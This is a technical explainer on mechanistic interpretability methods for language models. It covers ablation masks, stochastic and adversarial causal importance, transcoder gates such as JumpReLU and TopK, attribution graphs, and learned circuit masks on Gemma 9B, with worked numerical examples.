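# Sparse transcoders and causal importance functions: attributing a language model's behaviour with learned masks

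## Masks, ablation and what it means to attribute a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A language model learns its procedure for picking the next word during training and stores it in millions or billions of unlabelled numbers, from which researchers try to recover it. One group of methods breaks the network into many small parts and learns, for each input, which parts can be switched off without changing the output. The parts that must stay on serve as the explanation. If a model continues a sentence with "her" and only a few parts had to stay on, an observer will want to attribute the word to those parts and say that they caused it. How far that is justified depends on how the researchers switched the other parts off and what they claim about the parts that remained.

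### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back in. The running total for each token across the layers is called the residual stream. A layer has two halves. In the attention half, several attention heads work in parallel, each moving information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other half, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token separately, passing its vector through a wide row of neurons, units that each output one number. Both halves work mostly by multiplying vectors by weight matrices, the tables of numbers that training adjusts. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into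 a probability for every possible next token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studied a small transformer with four layers. Its vectors have 768 entries, and each layer has six heads, 3,072 neurons and six weight matrices, four for attention and two for the MLP. Those 24 matrices hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, and the table that turns tokens into vectors holds nearly all the rest.

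Neurons and attention heads are the obvious parts to divide such a network into, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is some property of the input, such as "is written in French". A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so surplus features must overlap, and a reading along one feature's direction picks up some of the others, which is called interference. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses a toy network that represents five features in two dimensions. The five directions can settle 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. A reading along one of them then includes about 0.31 of a neighbouring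 feature's value and −0.81 of the value of a feature two corners away. A unit that outputs zero for anything negative, with a small offset, can remove this interference as long as few features are present at once. But each of the two coordinates responds to at least four of the five features, so neither has a meaning of its own.

Superposition is one possible reason a neuron responds to several things, but Shi and colleagues point out that this also happens when features are perpendicular to each other and lie at an angle to the neurons. Some researchers still favour neurons as the unit of analysis, as the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) suggests.

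Similarly, one computation can be spread over several attention heads. In the 67-million-parameter model, one head in the second layer directs most of its attention, on average, to the previous token. Other heads in that layer also give the previous token substantial weight, so labelling the first one "the previous-token head" would be incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues found a single piece of one attention matrix, spread over the heads, whose removal sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing most other pieces of the matrix hardly changed that attention.

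### Switching parts off

Ablation means removing part of a network, or scaling it down, to see whether the output changes. Researchers who ablate neurons or heads can set the part's activation (the value it produces) to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to its value on another prompt. Using the average, called mean ablation, is common but has known faults. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which relies on it, notes that it can push the model into states outside its normal range, affect measured performance unpredictably, and erase variation the model may depend on. The choice between means and zeros may matter less than these faults suggest. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scored how necessary selected sets of components were, averaged over six tasks. Sets picked by one selection method scored 0.59 with means and 0.56 with zeros, while sets picked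 by another scored 0.14 and 0.11, so the selection method affected the score far more than the type of ablation did.

A mask is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies part of a model, where 0 removes the part and 1 leaves it unchanged. Masks can act on activations or on weights. If a weight matrix is written as a sum of simpler matrices, masking multiplies each of them by its own number before adding them up. A mask of 0 drops that matrix from the sum, with no need to choose a substitute value.

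Methods that learn masks all balance roughly the same two objectives. A reconstruction loss penalises differences between the output of the masked or replaced network and that of the target model, the trained network being explained. For language models this loss is usually KL divergence, which measures how much the two networks' probability distributions over next tokens differ. A second penalty reduces the number of parts that stay on, which researchers report as L0, the average number active on one token. Both terms are needed because the easiest way to minimise the reconstruction loss alone is to keep every part, while the penalty alone would favour keeping none. The explanation therefore depends on the relative weight of the two terms, which researchers set by hand.

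### Three parts and one output

A mask that makes this trade-off well might lead us to claim three things: the parts it keeps are sufficient for the output, they are necessary for it, and they are how the model computes it. An example using a small sum is enough to show that these claims are not equivalent.

Suppose a network's output on some input is the sum of what three parts write. A writes +3, B writes −3 and C writes +2, so the output is 2. A mask that keeps only C also gives 2, so C is sufficient to reproduce the output with zero error, using one part instead of three. But removing any one part from the full network changes the output, to −1 without A, 5 without B and 0 without C, so all three parts are necessary by this test.

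The standard scores for circuits do not capture the difference. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* scores circuits on faithfulness and completeness. Let m(S) be the measured behaviour when only the parts in S are on, with M the whole model and ∅ no parts. Faithfulness is (m(circuit) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)), and completeness is the same fraction with everything except the circuit left on. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. If C is the circuit and removing a part sets it to zero, faithfulness is 2/2 = 1 and completeness is 0/2 = 0, because A and B cancel. These scores are perfect, but they don't show the effects of A and B because both tests always switch them on or off together.

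A part of a model can also be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted small circuits of neurons for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.95. With 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits reached that level, but removing the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less for only 11. For some of the others, much of the probability remained, which suggests that the model has redundant pathways to the same word. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a set of 189 attention heads that performs better alone than the intact model does, although none of the heads with the main roles is individually necessary in the intact model. By contrast, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found in four models that the sets of connections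 that could produce the behaviour alone were often large, yet removing just the 20 highest-ranked connections brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every model.

Redundancy complicates causal claims about a model's parts. Suppose either D or E is enough to produce an output, and having both on adds nothing. If D is removed, E compensates, which researchers call self-repair. On the ordinary counterfactual test, the output does not depend on D, because it would have been the same without D. But one of the two has to stay on, and a mask that keeps only D is as good as one that keeps only E. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) accept that a part can therefore count as causally important for an output that does not causally depend on it.

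### Three ways of using a mask

Both tests of C moved A and B together, so the remedy is to move them separately. Give each part a causal importance g between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the part can go on this input and 1 means that it cannot. Every permitted mask then has the form

m = g + (1 − g) r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1.

An importance of 1 forces the mask to be 1, an importance of 0.95 allows at most five per cent of the part to be removed, and an importance of 0 allows any amount to be removed. Direct masking sets r to 0, so the masks equal the learned importances. Stochastic masking draws r at random for each part. Adversarial masking uses an optimiser to search for the values of r that damage the output most.

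In the earlier sum, C has importance 1 and A and B have importance 0. Direct masking gives 2 and no error. Under stochastic masking the output is 2 + 3(m_A − m_B), so the squared error is 9(m_A − m_B)². The average squared difference between two independent random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so the mean squared error is 9 × 1/6 = 1.5. An adversary can set the mask on A to 1 and the mask on B to 0, which gives an output of 5 and a squared error of 9. If A and B both count as important, their masks stay at 1 and the error is 0 however r is chosen. The table gives the squared errors, including those for the case where A counts as important but B does not.

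| Parts with importance 1 | Direct | Stochastic (mean) | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 9 |
| A and C | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss also includes a sparsity penalty, say 0.5 for each part counted as important. Under direct masking, the total loss is 0.5 for C alone and 1.5 for all three parts, so C alone is better. Under stochastic masking, C alone has a loss of 2, so the full set is better at 1.5. If the penalty is raised to 1, C alone is better again under stochastic masking, at 2.5 against 3, but the full set is still better under adversarial masking, at 3 against 10. Stochastic masking therefore identifies the cancelling pair as important only when the sparsity penalty is small enough.

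In their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues state the principle that every subset of parts that includes the important ones should be enough to produce the output. Direct masking checks only one such subset. They report that adding direct masking to the training loss would make near-perfect scores trivial to reach without capturing any more of the model's computation. They also think masks from earlier work, which used the learned values directly as ablations, are very unlikely to hold up under adversarial masking, though they infer this from how those masks were produced. In a real network, adversarial masking gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, because the optimiser takes a finite number of steps and may miss the most damaging combination.

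The result also depends on how the parts are divided. If we merge A and B into one part, that part writes 0, so any mask on it leaves the output at 2, and C alone passes all three tests. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a version of this in their method. It tests small pieces separately and groups them afterwards, which is stricter than testing the finished groups.

### The same output by another route

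Mechanistic faithfulness means that the parts compute the output in the same way as the target model, as well as matching the output itself. But in work on circuits, "faithfulness" alone usually means something different. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) defines it as the degree to which the circuit replicates the full model's performance, which amounts to sufficiency.

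Many algorithms can sort a list, and the sorted list does not reveal which one ran. Olah (2025) gives this example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, then studies a network that computes the absolute value of each input number separately. He trained a transcoder on it, a wide and sparsely active network that learns to imitate one MLP layer's output from its input, and the transcoder recovered the right solution. He then repeated a single data point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, in 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder developed a unit that recognised this point and produced its whole answer, although the original network has no such unit. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because it activates one unit instead of three, and Olah found that the effect grew with both the repetition and the penalty. He calls the note very preliminary.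 *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found a similar effect in a toy model of logical functions, where transcoders that write to several layers replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still matched the behaviour. Its evidence that this happens in real language models is also preliminary.

Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example of this problem, an imaginary decomposition with one component for each training example. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own example and has importance 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Direct masking then shows no error on the training set, even though the decomposition is a lookup table built without examining the model's internals. Random or adversarial masks do produce errors, because they partly turn on components that should be irrelevant, and these interfere with the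 output. This is the main argument for the harsher tests, which rule out a large class of false accounts. But the same paper calls reconstruction quality necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness.

### Gates and causal importance functions

Transcoders and parameter decomposition both leave most parts off on any one token, but they determine which parts are off in different ways. In a transcoder, which is a substitute network, each unit, or latent, computes a number from the layer's input and contributes nothing if that number falls below a threshold. An "off" latent is therefore one whose number was low, and ordinary transcoder training does not test what the output would be with that latent half on. Parameter decomposition uses a causal importance function, a separate network that takes the target model's activations as input and predicts an importance for every subcomponent.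 Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, one term in the sum that makes up one of the model's weight matrices. Here "off" is a prediction that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, would do no harm, and the training procedure checks that prediction by ablation.

The first two cases concern transcoders and a search for circuits among sparse latents in Gemma 9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model. The search learns one mask per task. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) then introduces causal importance functions on toy networks. Its adversarial successor, VPD, applies them to the 67-million-parameter model, where it can be compared with transcoders. The remaining cases are a pronoun prediction for which one mask keeps six components and another keeps 150, and experiments that remove or edit the weights a mask selects.

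## Transcoders: latents gated by a threshold

A transcoder stands in for one MLP layer, and its gate decides which of its latents are active on each token.

### Encoder, gate and decoder

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) published the first detailed study of transcoders, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They wanted to avoid a problem with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation vector from a few latents and so describe what the vector contains. Suppose a latent before an MLP layer responds to Polish surnames, and on some prompt it helps activate another latent after the layer. The connection between them passes through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so its strength changes with the input. Measuring it on one prompt doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the second latent, or whether Polish ones always do.

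A transcoder replaces those neurons. Write x for the vector entering the MLP layer. Each latent j has an encoder vector e_j, a bias b_j and a decoder vector d_j. The encoder computes a pre-activation, h_j = e_j · x + b_j, which is large when x points along e_j. The gate turns h_j into an activation z_j. In the original design z_j equals h_j if that is positive and 0 otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. The decoder multiplies each decoder vector by its latent's activation and adds up the results, together with a constant vector:

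TC(x) = Σ z_j d_j + b_dec

To train the transcoder, researchers run the target model over a large body of text, record x and the layer's true output MLP(x) for each token, and adjust the vectors and biases to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ z_j

The first term is the reconstruction loss, measured here on one layer's output rather than on next-token predictions. The second is an L1 penalty, which increases with the latents' activations and is weighted by λ.

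Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and two other open models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. They tried to interpret 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which came from which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's. Transcoders also traded off sparsity and accuracy at least as well as sparse autoencoders, although the team had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders. Researchers have since revised the gate, the output and the range of layers a latent can write to.

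### Gates

The L1 penalty is meant only to switch latents on or off, but it also shrinks the active ones. For example, if a latent's decoder vector has length 1 and the reconstruction is best when the latent is 4, then with λ = 1 the loss (4 − z)² + z is smallest at z = 3.5. Later gates separate whether a latent is active from how large it is. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes any pre-activation above it unchanged, and sets the rest to 0. Ordinary gradients cannot train the threshold because a small change in it usually leaves the output unchanged, so researchers substitute an artificial gradient close to the threshold.

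TopK removes the threshold and the penalty. It keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to 0, so researchers choose the sparsity directly. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token across a batch, so hard tokens can use more latents than easy ones. The table applies each gate to a token with pre-activations 4, 1.2, 0.3 and −2. For BatchTopK, the batch also contains a second token with pre-activations 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and −1.

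| Gate | What it keeps | Activations on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | every positive value | 4, 1.2, 0.3, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds at 1 | values above the threshold | 4, 1.2, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 1 | the largest value on the token | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 1 | the two largest values in the batch | 4, 1.2, 0, 0 |

Under BatchTopK, the second token gets no active latents, and the first would have kept only one if it had shared the batch with a harder token. A gate that depends on the rest of the batch is unsuitable for studying a single prompt, so researchers replace it after training with a fixed threshold estimated for each latent.

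Another variant, the skip transcoder, leaves the gate unchanged and adds a linear term to the output. It computes TC(x) + W x, where W is a matrix learned along with the other parameters. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, report that skip transcoders improve on sparse autoencoders in the trade-off between interpretability and damage to the model's predictions. W handles the part of the layer that is close to linear, leaving the rest to the latents. But W has no gate, so it acts on every token, and the sparsity penalty doesn't limit how much of the computation passes through it.

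### Latents that write to several layers

Researchers can train one transcoder per layer and chain them together, but the chains get long because successive layers often amplify the same information. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a path of seven latents, all for Copenhagen (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). They used cross-layer transcoders instead. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder takes its input at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for that layer and each later one. The predicted MLP output of a layer is the sum of what all latents at that layer and earlier ones write to it. On the Copenhagen prompt, this collapsed the path into latents in the first layer.

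They used JumpReLU gates and a penalty of λ tanh(c · ‖d_j‖ · z_j) for each latent, where ‖d_j‖ is the combined length of all its decoder vectors. Without the length, training could lower the penalty and leave the output unchanged by halving a latent's activation and doubling its decoder vectors. The tanh function flattens out at 1. With c and the length both equal to 1, the penalty is 0.76 λ for a latent at 1 and 0.999 λ for a latent at 4, so shrinking a strongly active latent reduces the penalty very little.

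On an 18-layer research model, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, with 88 latents active per token on average. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, one with 30 million latents had an error of 21.7 per cent, with 235 active. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced all of that model's MLP layers at once, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts, all of which the original model completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

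Outside Anthropic, *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides an open library for training cross-layer transcoders. Training one on eight high-end GPUs took about five hours for GPT-2 and seventeen and a half for Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Both transcoders explained about 75 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs. In the GPT-2 run, explained variance peaked early and then fell as the sparsity penalty increased, while more and more latents died (stopped activating on any input).

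Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, looked for a gate that suits this architecture better, using Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with eight billion parameters and 36 layers. Layer-by-layer TopK keeps ten latents per token in every layer, although the unexplained variance ranged from under 4 per cent in the last layer to over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19. Their gate pools the latents of all layers, scores each by its rectified pre-activation times the length of its decoder vectors, and keeps the 360 highest-scoring latents on each token. This is the same total as ten per layer, but the number kept can differ between layers.

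| Gate | Active latents per token | Unexplained variance | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| BatchTopK across layers, fixed thresholds | 289 | 29.04% | not reported |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |

The new gate gave 12 to 14 latents to most of layers 10 to 22 and fewer than one to the last layer. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers and got worse in the last nine, for an average gain of about half a percentage point over TopK within each layer. BatchTopK had reached 26.98 per cent during training. It did worse at inference because Zhuo and colleagues estimated each latent's threshold from batches in which that latent was active, which made the thresholds too high for rarely active latents.

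JumpReLU does badly here, but the comparison tests only one way of training it. The baseline's penalty pushes the number of active latents towards a target of 360 but weakens as the number approaches it, so the number stalled at 452. Zhuo and colleagues did not test Anthropic's tanh penalty, which works differently. The practical advantages of fixing the number of active latents are more convincing. Researchers no longer have to retrain repeatedly to find a penalty that gives the sparsity they want, and a decoder that handles only the 360 active latents made each training step 2.9 times as fast as in the baseline.

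### Reading off an attribution

The residual stream is a running total, and every later latent computes its pre-activation as a dot product with it. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the pre-activation splits into one term for each thing that wrote to the stream. The term for an earlier latent j in the pre-activation of a later latent i is

z_j × (d_j · e_i)

that is, j's activation times the dot product of j's decoder vector with i's encoder vector. For a cross-layer transcoder, d_j becomes the sum of the decoder vectors that j writes to the layers before i.

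In a small example, the residual stream has three dimensions, and latent i has encoder vector (1, −1, 0.5), no bias and a threshold of 2. An earlier latent j has decoder vector (2, 0, 1) and activation 3. The dot product of j's decoder vector and i's encoder vector is 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5, so j contributes 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 to i's input. Another latent k has decoder vector (0, 1, 1) and activation 2, and contributes 2 × (−0.5) = −1. The token's embedding, the vector it starts with, is (1, 0, 0.4) and contributes 1.2. The earlier layer's transcoder has an error of (0.4, 0.2, 0.2), the part of the true output it missed, which contributes 0.3. The total is 8, which is above the threshold, so i's activation is 8.

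These numbers add up exactly to the total, but they do not give the effect of removing a latent. Removing j would lower the total to 0.5, which is below the threshold, so i would switch off and its activation would fall by 8, more than the 7.5 attributed to j.

The weight of 2.5 between j and i is the same on every input, and only the activation depends on the prompt. If j is active at 0.4 on another token, it contributes 1. Dunefsky and colleagues made this separation their main argument for transcoders, because the fixed weights can show what a latent responds to without any example inputs. They multiplied the encoder vector of a first-layer latent by the embedding of every token in GPT-2's vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "kowski", "chenko" and "zyk", the endings of Eastern European surnames. They also studied a latent in a later layer without reading any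 of the text that activates it. Its strongest contributions came from latents for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, so they guessed that it responds to semicolons inside academic citations. The examples that activated it most confirmed the guess.

But the fixed part is less reliable on its own than this suggests, because latents interfere with each other, as features in superposition do. Millions of latents write to a few thousand dimensions, so nearly every pair has some nonzero weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games, many had no evident link to games. The list made more sense when they multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly the source is active when the target is active. However, this correction uses statistics from a dataset,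 and some extremely small weights ranked high mainly because the two latents are often active together. So in general the weight alone is not enough to tell how two latents interact, and researchers have to specify the data over which they are generalising.

The formula covers latents on the same token. Across tokens, a contribution passes through an attention head, which assigns an attention weight to each earlier token and transforms what it copies from there with a fixed matrix. If the weight is 0.4 on the token where j is active at 3, and the dot product of j's transformed decoder vector with e_i is 3, the contribution is 0.4 × 3 × 3 = 3.6. The calculation holds the attention weights fixed at their values on the prompt. It does the same with the normalisation factor, the number by which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer, although this number depends on everything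 in the stream. Fixing both makes the sums exact, but it also means that the method can't detect a latent that matters because it redirects attention.

Ameisen and colleagues show a likely case of this. Given the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and an opening bracket followed by N, the model completes the acronym with DAG. In the attribution graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to latents for the corresponding letter, while "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends.

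Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement model, in which transcoder outputs replace all MLP outputs, from a local one, which adds the reconstruction error back to recover the original outputs. Attribution graphs describe the local model. Each error is a node with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoder doesn't explain how the error arises. The local model therefore gives exactly the target model's output on the prompt, however good or bad the latents are, so this match is not evidence for the latents.

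The replacement score is a better indicator. It is the share of influence, traced along all paths from the prompt to the predicted token, that passes through no error node. Averaged over 100 prompts, it was 0.617 for the gate of Zhuo and colleagues, 0.589 for JumpReLU and 0.577 for TopK within each layer. Even with the best of these, more than a third of the influence passes through error nodes.

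The scores don't measure whether the target model works the way the graph describes. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale and require an intervention for those near the top. Ameisen and colleagues therefore altered latents and injected the change into the target model. When Haiku is asked for 36 + 59, one group of latents handles the last digit and another handles the rough size of the answer. When they reversed the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. Over many pairs of latents in the 18-layer model, the influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier latent.

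Agreement was weaker for the local replacement model as a whole. One layer after a perturbation, its response pointed in roughly the same direction as the target model's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies compounded over further layers, and the sizes of the responses diverged badly, more so for larger transcoders. The perturbation experiments on individual prompts also held attention patterns fixed, so they share the graph's main limitation of missing effects that act through changes in attention.

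### A mechanism the model does not have

The absolute-value network that Olah studied is small enough to show where such a gap can come from. The network computes |x_i| for each input number as ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i), two neurons per position. In the training data each number is drawn evenly from −1 to 1 with some probability and is otherwise 0. The extra latent that the transcoder learned from the repeated point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) has p as both its encoder and its decoder direction. A simple version of it is

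p × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

At p the sum is 3, the latent has activation 1, and it correctly writes 1 in all three positions. Olah found that the ordinary latents for those positions had rotated so that they stay off at p.

The two mechanisms give the same output at p but different outputs near it. For example, if we lower the third input to 0.5, the target network outputs 1, 1 and 0.5. The extra latent then has activation 0.5 and on its own outputs 0.5 in all three positions, because its single activation sets all three values, which the network treats separately.

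Olah proposes to fix this by training on that disagreement. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of how fast each output changes with each input. At p, the part of the network's Jacobian for the first three positions has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, whereas the extra latent's Jacobian has 1 in all nine places, so the squared difference is 6. Jacobian matching adds this squared difference to the training loss. Computing it in full for a real layer would take far too much computation, so Olah estimates it by comparing how the two layers respond to a nudge in a random direction. In the toy model the memorised latent disappeared, though the latents for the three positions remained slightly rotated.

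He points out two difficulties. First, training can match the Jacobian with little penalty by using latents with large weights and very negative biases, which affect the slope while they are barely active. Second, a perfect match may be undesirable. In a network with superposition, the neurons that carry an active feature also carry others, and these add small terms to the Jacobian that an explanation should probably leave out. He does not test the remedy on a language model in the note.

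Cross-layer transcoders have more room to diverge, because a single latent can stand in for several steps. In Ameisen and colleagues' Copenhagen example, with a transcoder per layer, latents for Copenhagen activate one for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforce each other through the layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this reinforcement. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in real language models the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour, in which case at most one circuit can be right.

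### Switching whole linear maps

A transcoder latent always writes in the same direction, and its activation only sets how strongly. Computation that depends smoothly on the input therefore needs many latents. In the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues found separate latents for combinations such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Other research suggests that models arrange numbers in a geometric pattern on which simple transformations can do arithmetic. Separate latents for each combination don't capture that structure.

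Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, let each gate control a matrix. Their replacement for an MLP layer computes

f(x) = Σ φ(e_t · x − b_t) × (U_t V_t x)

For each transform t, the encoder vector e_t and threshold b_t determine the size of the gate φ, and the matrix U_t V_t acts on the whole input, so a transform that is on can write different things for different inputs. The sparsity penalty multiplies each gate's value by the size of its matrix, much as a transcoder's penalty uses the length of the decoder vector. Skip transcoders also contain a linear map, but only one, which is always on.

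Full matrices would need too many parameters, so the transforms have limited rank. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it can write to. The best mixture for the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku had N transforms of rank 512, 2N of rank 256, and so on down to 16N of rank 32, so that each rank had about the same number of parameters. At equal sparsity, the smallest mixtures had lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation.

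They also compared Jacobians, this time on the 18-layer model. The mixtures matched the original layer's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did at the same sparsity, and larger transcoders matched it less well than smaller ones. Part of the reason is that with 50 latents active, a transcoder's output can respond to changes in its input in at most 50 independent directions, while 50 active transforms of rank 32 allow up to 1,600.

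The gates are about as readable as latents. For example, one transform is active on full stops and another on Spanish text. It is harder to describe what a transform does to its input. Lindsey and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to name the inputs and outputs, and some of the results were redundant, such as a "France" transform carrying information from a "France" latent to a "Paris" latent. They describe the method as preliminary, but it brings the gate closer to the computation because the gate switches an operation on the input. Parameter decomposition goes further by gating matrices that are pieces of the target model's own weights.

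### Latents that are off

An active latent helps reconstruct the layer's output, as measured by a training loss averaged over a large amount of text, but it may not help with a particular prediction. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only some of the latents in a late layer of GPT-2 while the model completed sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next number should exceed 37. Performance rose as they added latents, then fell sharply when they added the 24th, which raised the scores of all the candidate years about equally.

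For a latent that is off, the loss contains even less information. Training computes the output with that latent at exactly 0, much like direct masking, so the loss would be the same whether switching the latent half on were harmless or ruined the reconstruction. In Olah's example, the extra latent gives the full answer at p and the three ordinary latents are off. If they were half on, the output in those positions would be 1.5 instead of 1. Stochastic masking would penalise this arrangement, unlike transcoder training.

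The meaning of "half on" is also unclear. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 2 and a pre-activation of 1.8 has an obvious value to restore, but one with a pre-activation of −3 does not, so we would have to invent a value.

Under TopK, whether a latent is off also depends on the other latents. With 360 places, the latent ranked 361st contributes nothing even if its pre-activation is large, and it would turn on if a higher-ranked latent dropped out. When layers share a budget, a latent in layer 5 can be off because latents in layer 30 scored higher, even though the target model computes layer 5 first, so nothing in layer 30 can affect it.

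## One mask per task: finding circuits among sparse latents in Gemma 9B

An active latent may make no difference to a given prediction. One remedy is to leave the latents unchanged and learn which of them the model needs for a single task. Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, which they describe as an interim report.

### Four dictionaries in the residual stream

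The experiment uses four sparse autoencoders in the residual stream, about ten layers apart. Later layers get all their input from that stream, so a mask on the latents at one point covers everything that can pass to the layers after it. The comparison method, from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), puts an autoencoder on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer, so an 80-layer model would need 240.

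That method also adds each autoencoder's reconstruction error back in as a node, as attribution graphs do. Caples and colleagues object that this rewards bad autoencoders. The less an autoencoder reconstructs, the more information its single error node carries, and the fewer latents the circuit needs to reach a given faithfulness. With only four autoencoders, they could leave the errors out and still recover much of the model's performance. The drawback is that their circuits show only which latents matter at four depths, not how the latents connect or which layer computed them. As one reader commented under the post, an autoencoder on the final layer alone would reproduce the behaviour but give almost no insight into how the model produced it.

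Two of the tasks are to predict the output of Python code. In one, the prompt defines a dictionary of names and ages and then looks up a name. The next token should be the first digit of the age if the name is there, and "Traceback", the start of Python's error message, if it isn't. The other does the same with positions in a list. A third task tests subject-verb agreement ("The carpenters that the dancers praise" should continue with "are"). The last tests indirect object identification ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary"). Performance is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right token minus its score for the wrong one. All prompts in a task follow the same template, so each position has a fixed role, and the mask has a separate entry for each latent at each position.

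### Continuous sparsification

Each entry in the final mask is either 1, which keeps the latent's activation, or 0, which replaces it with its average at that position. Ordinary gradients can't train such a switch, any more than they can a JumpReLU threshold, so Caples and colleagues borrowed a technique that Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, had devised for shrinking image classifiers. It gives every part a trainable number s and computes the mask as

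m = σ(βs), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the task loss plus λ times the sum of all the masks, while β rises exponentially from 1 to a large value (500 was enough in the experiments on image classifiers). A part with s = 0.3 has a mask of 0.57 when β is 1, 0.95 when it is 10 and 1.00 when it is 100. With s = −0.05, the mask goes from 0.49 to 0.38 to 0.01. Early on, all the masks are soft and training can still reverse a choice. Later, the sigmoid is almost a step, and the penalty is about λ for each remaining part. At the end, the sigmoid is removed, and the mask is 1 wherever s is positive and 0 elsewhere.

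Savarese and colleagues trained the masks together with the network's weights because they wanted a smaller network. When finding a circuit, the model's weights stay fixed and only the mask changes. The task loss on Gemma 9B measures how far the circuit's logit difference is from the full model's.

### What the masks recovered

The baseline, integrated gradients, estimates how much the logit difference would change if a latent's activation moved to its replacement value. It calculates this by adding up gradients along the straight line between the two values. It then keeps every latent whose estimate exceeds a threshold.

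On every task, the learned mask recovered more of the logit difference than integrated gradients did, and with fewer latents. The gap was widest on the dictionary task, where integrated gradients never exceeded 50 per cent, and narrowest on subject-verb agreement. The smallest circuit that Caples and colleagues highlight reached 95 per cent faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents. Indirect object identification needed many more, because a name must have a latent in each of the four autoencoders to pass through the model, even if nothing changes it in between.

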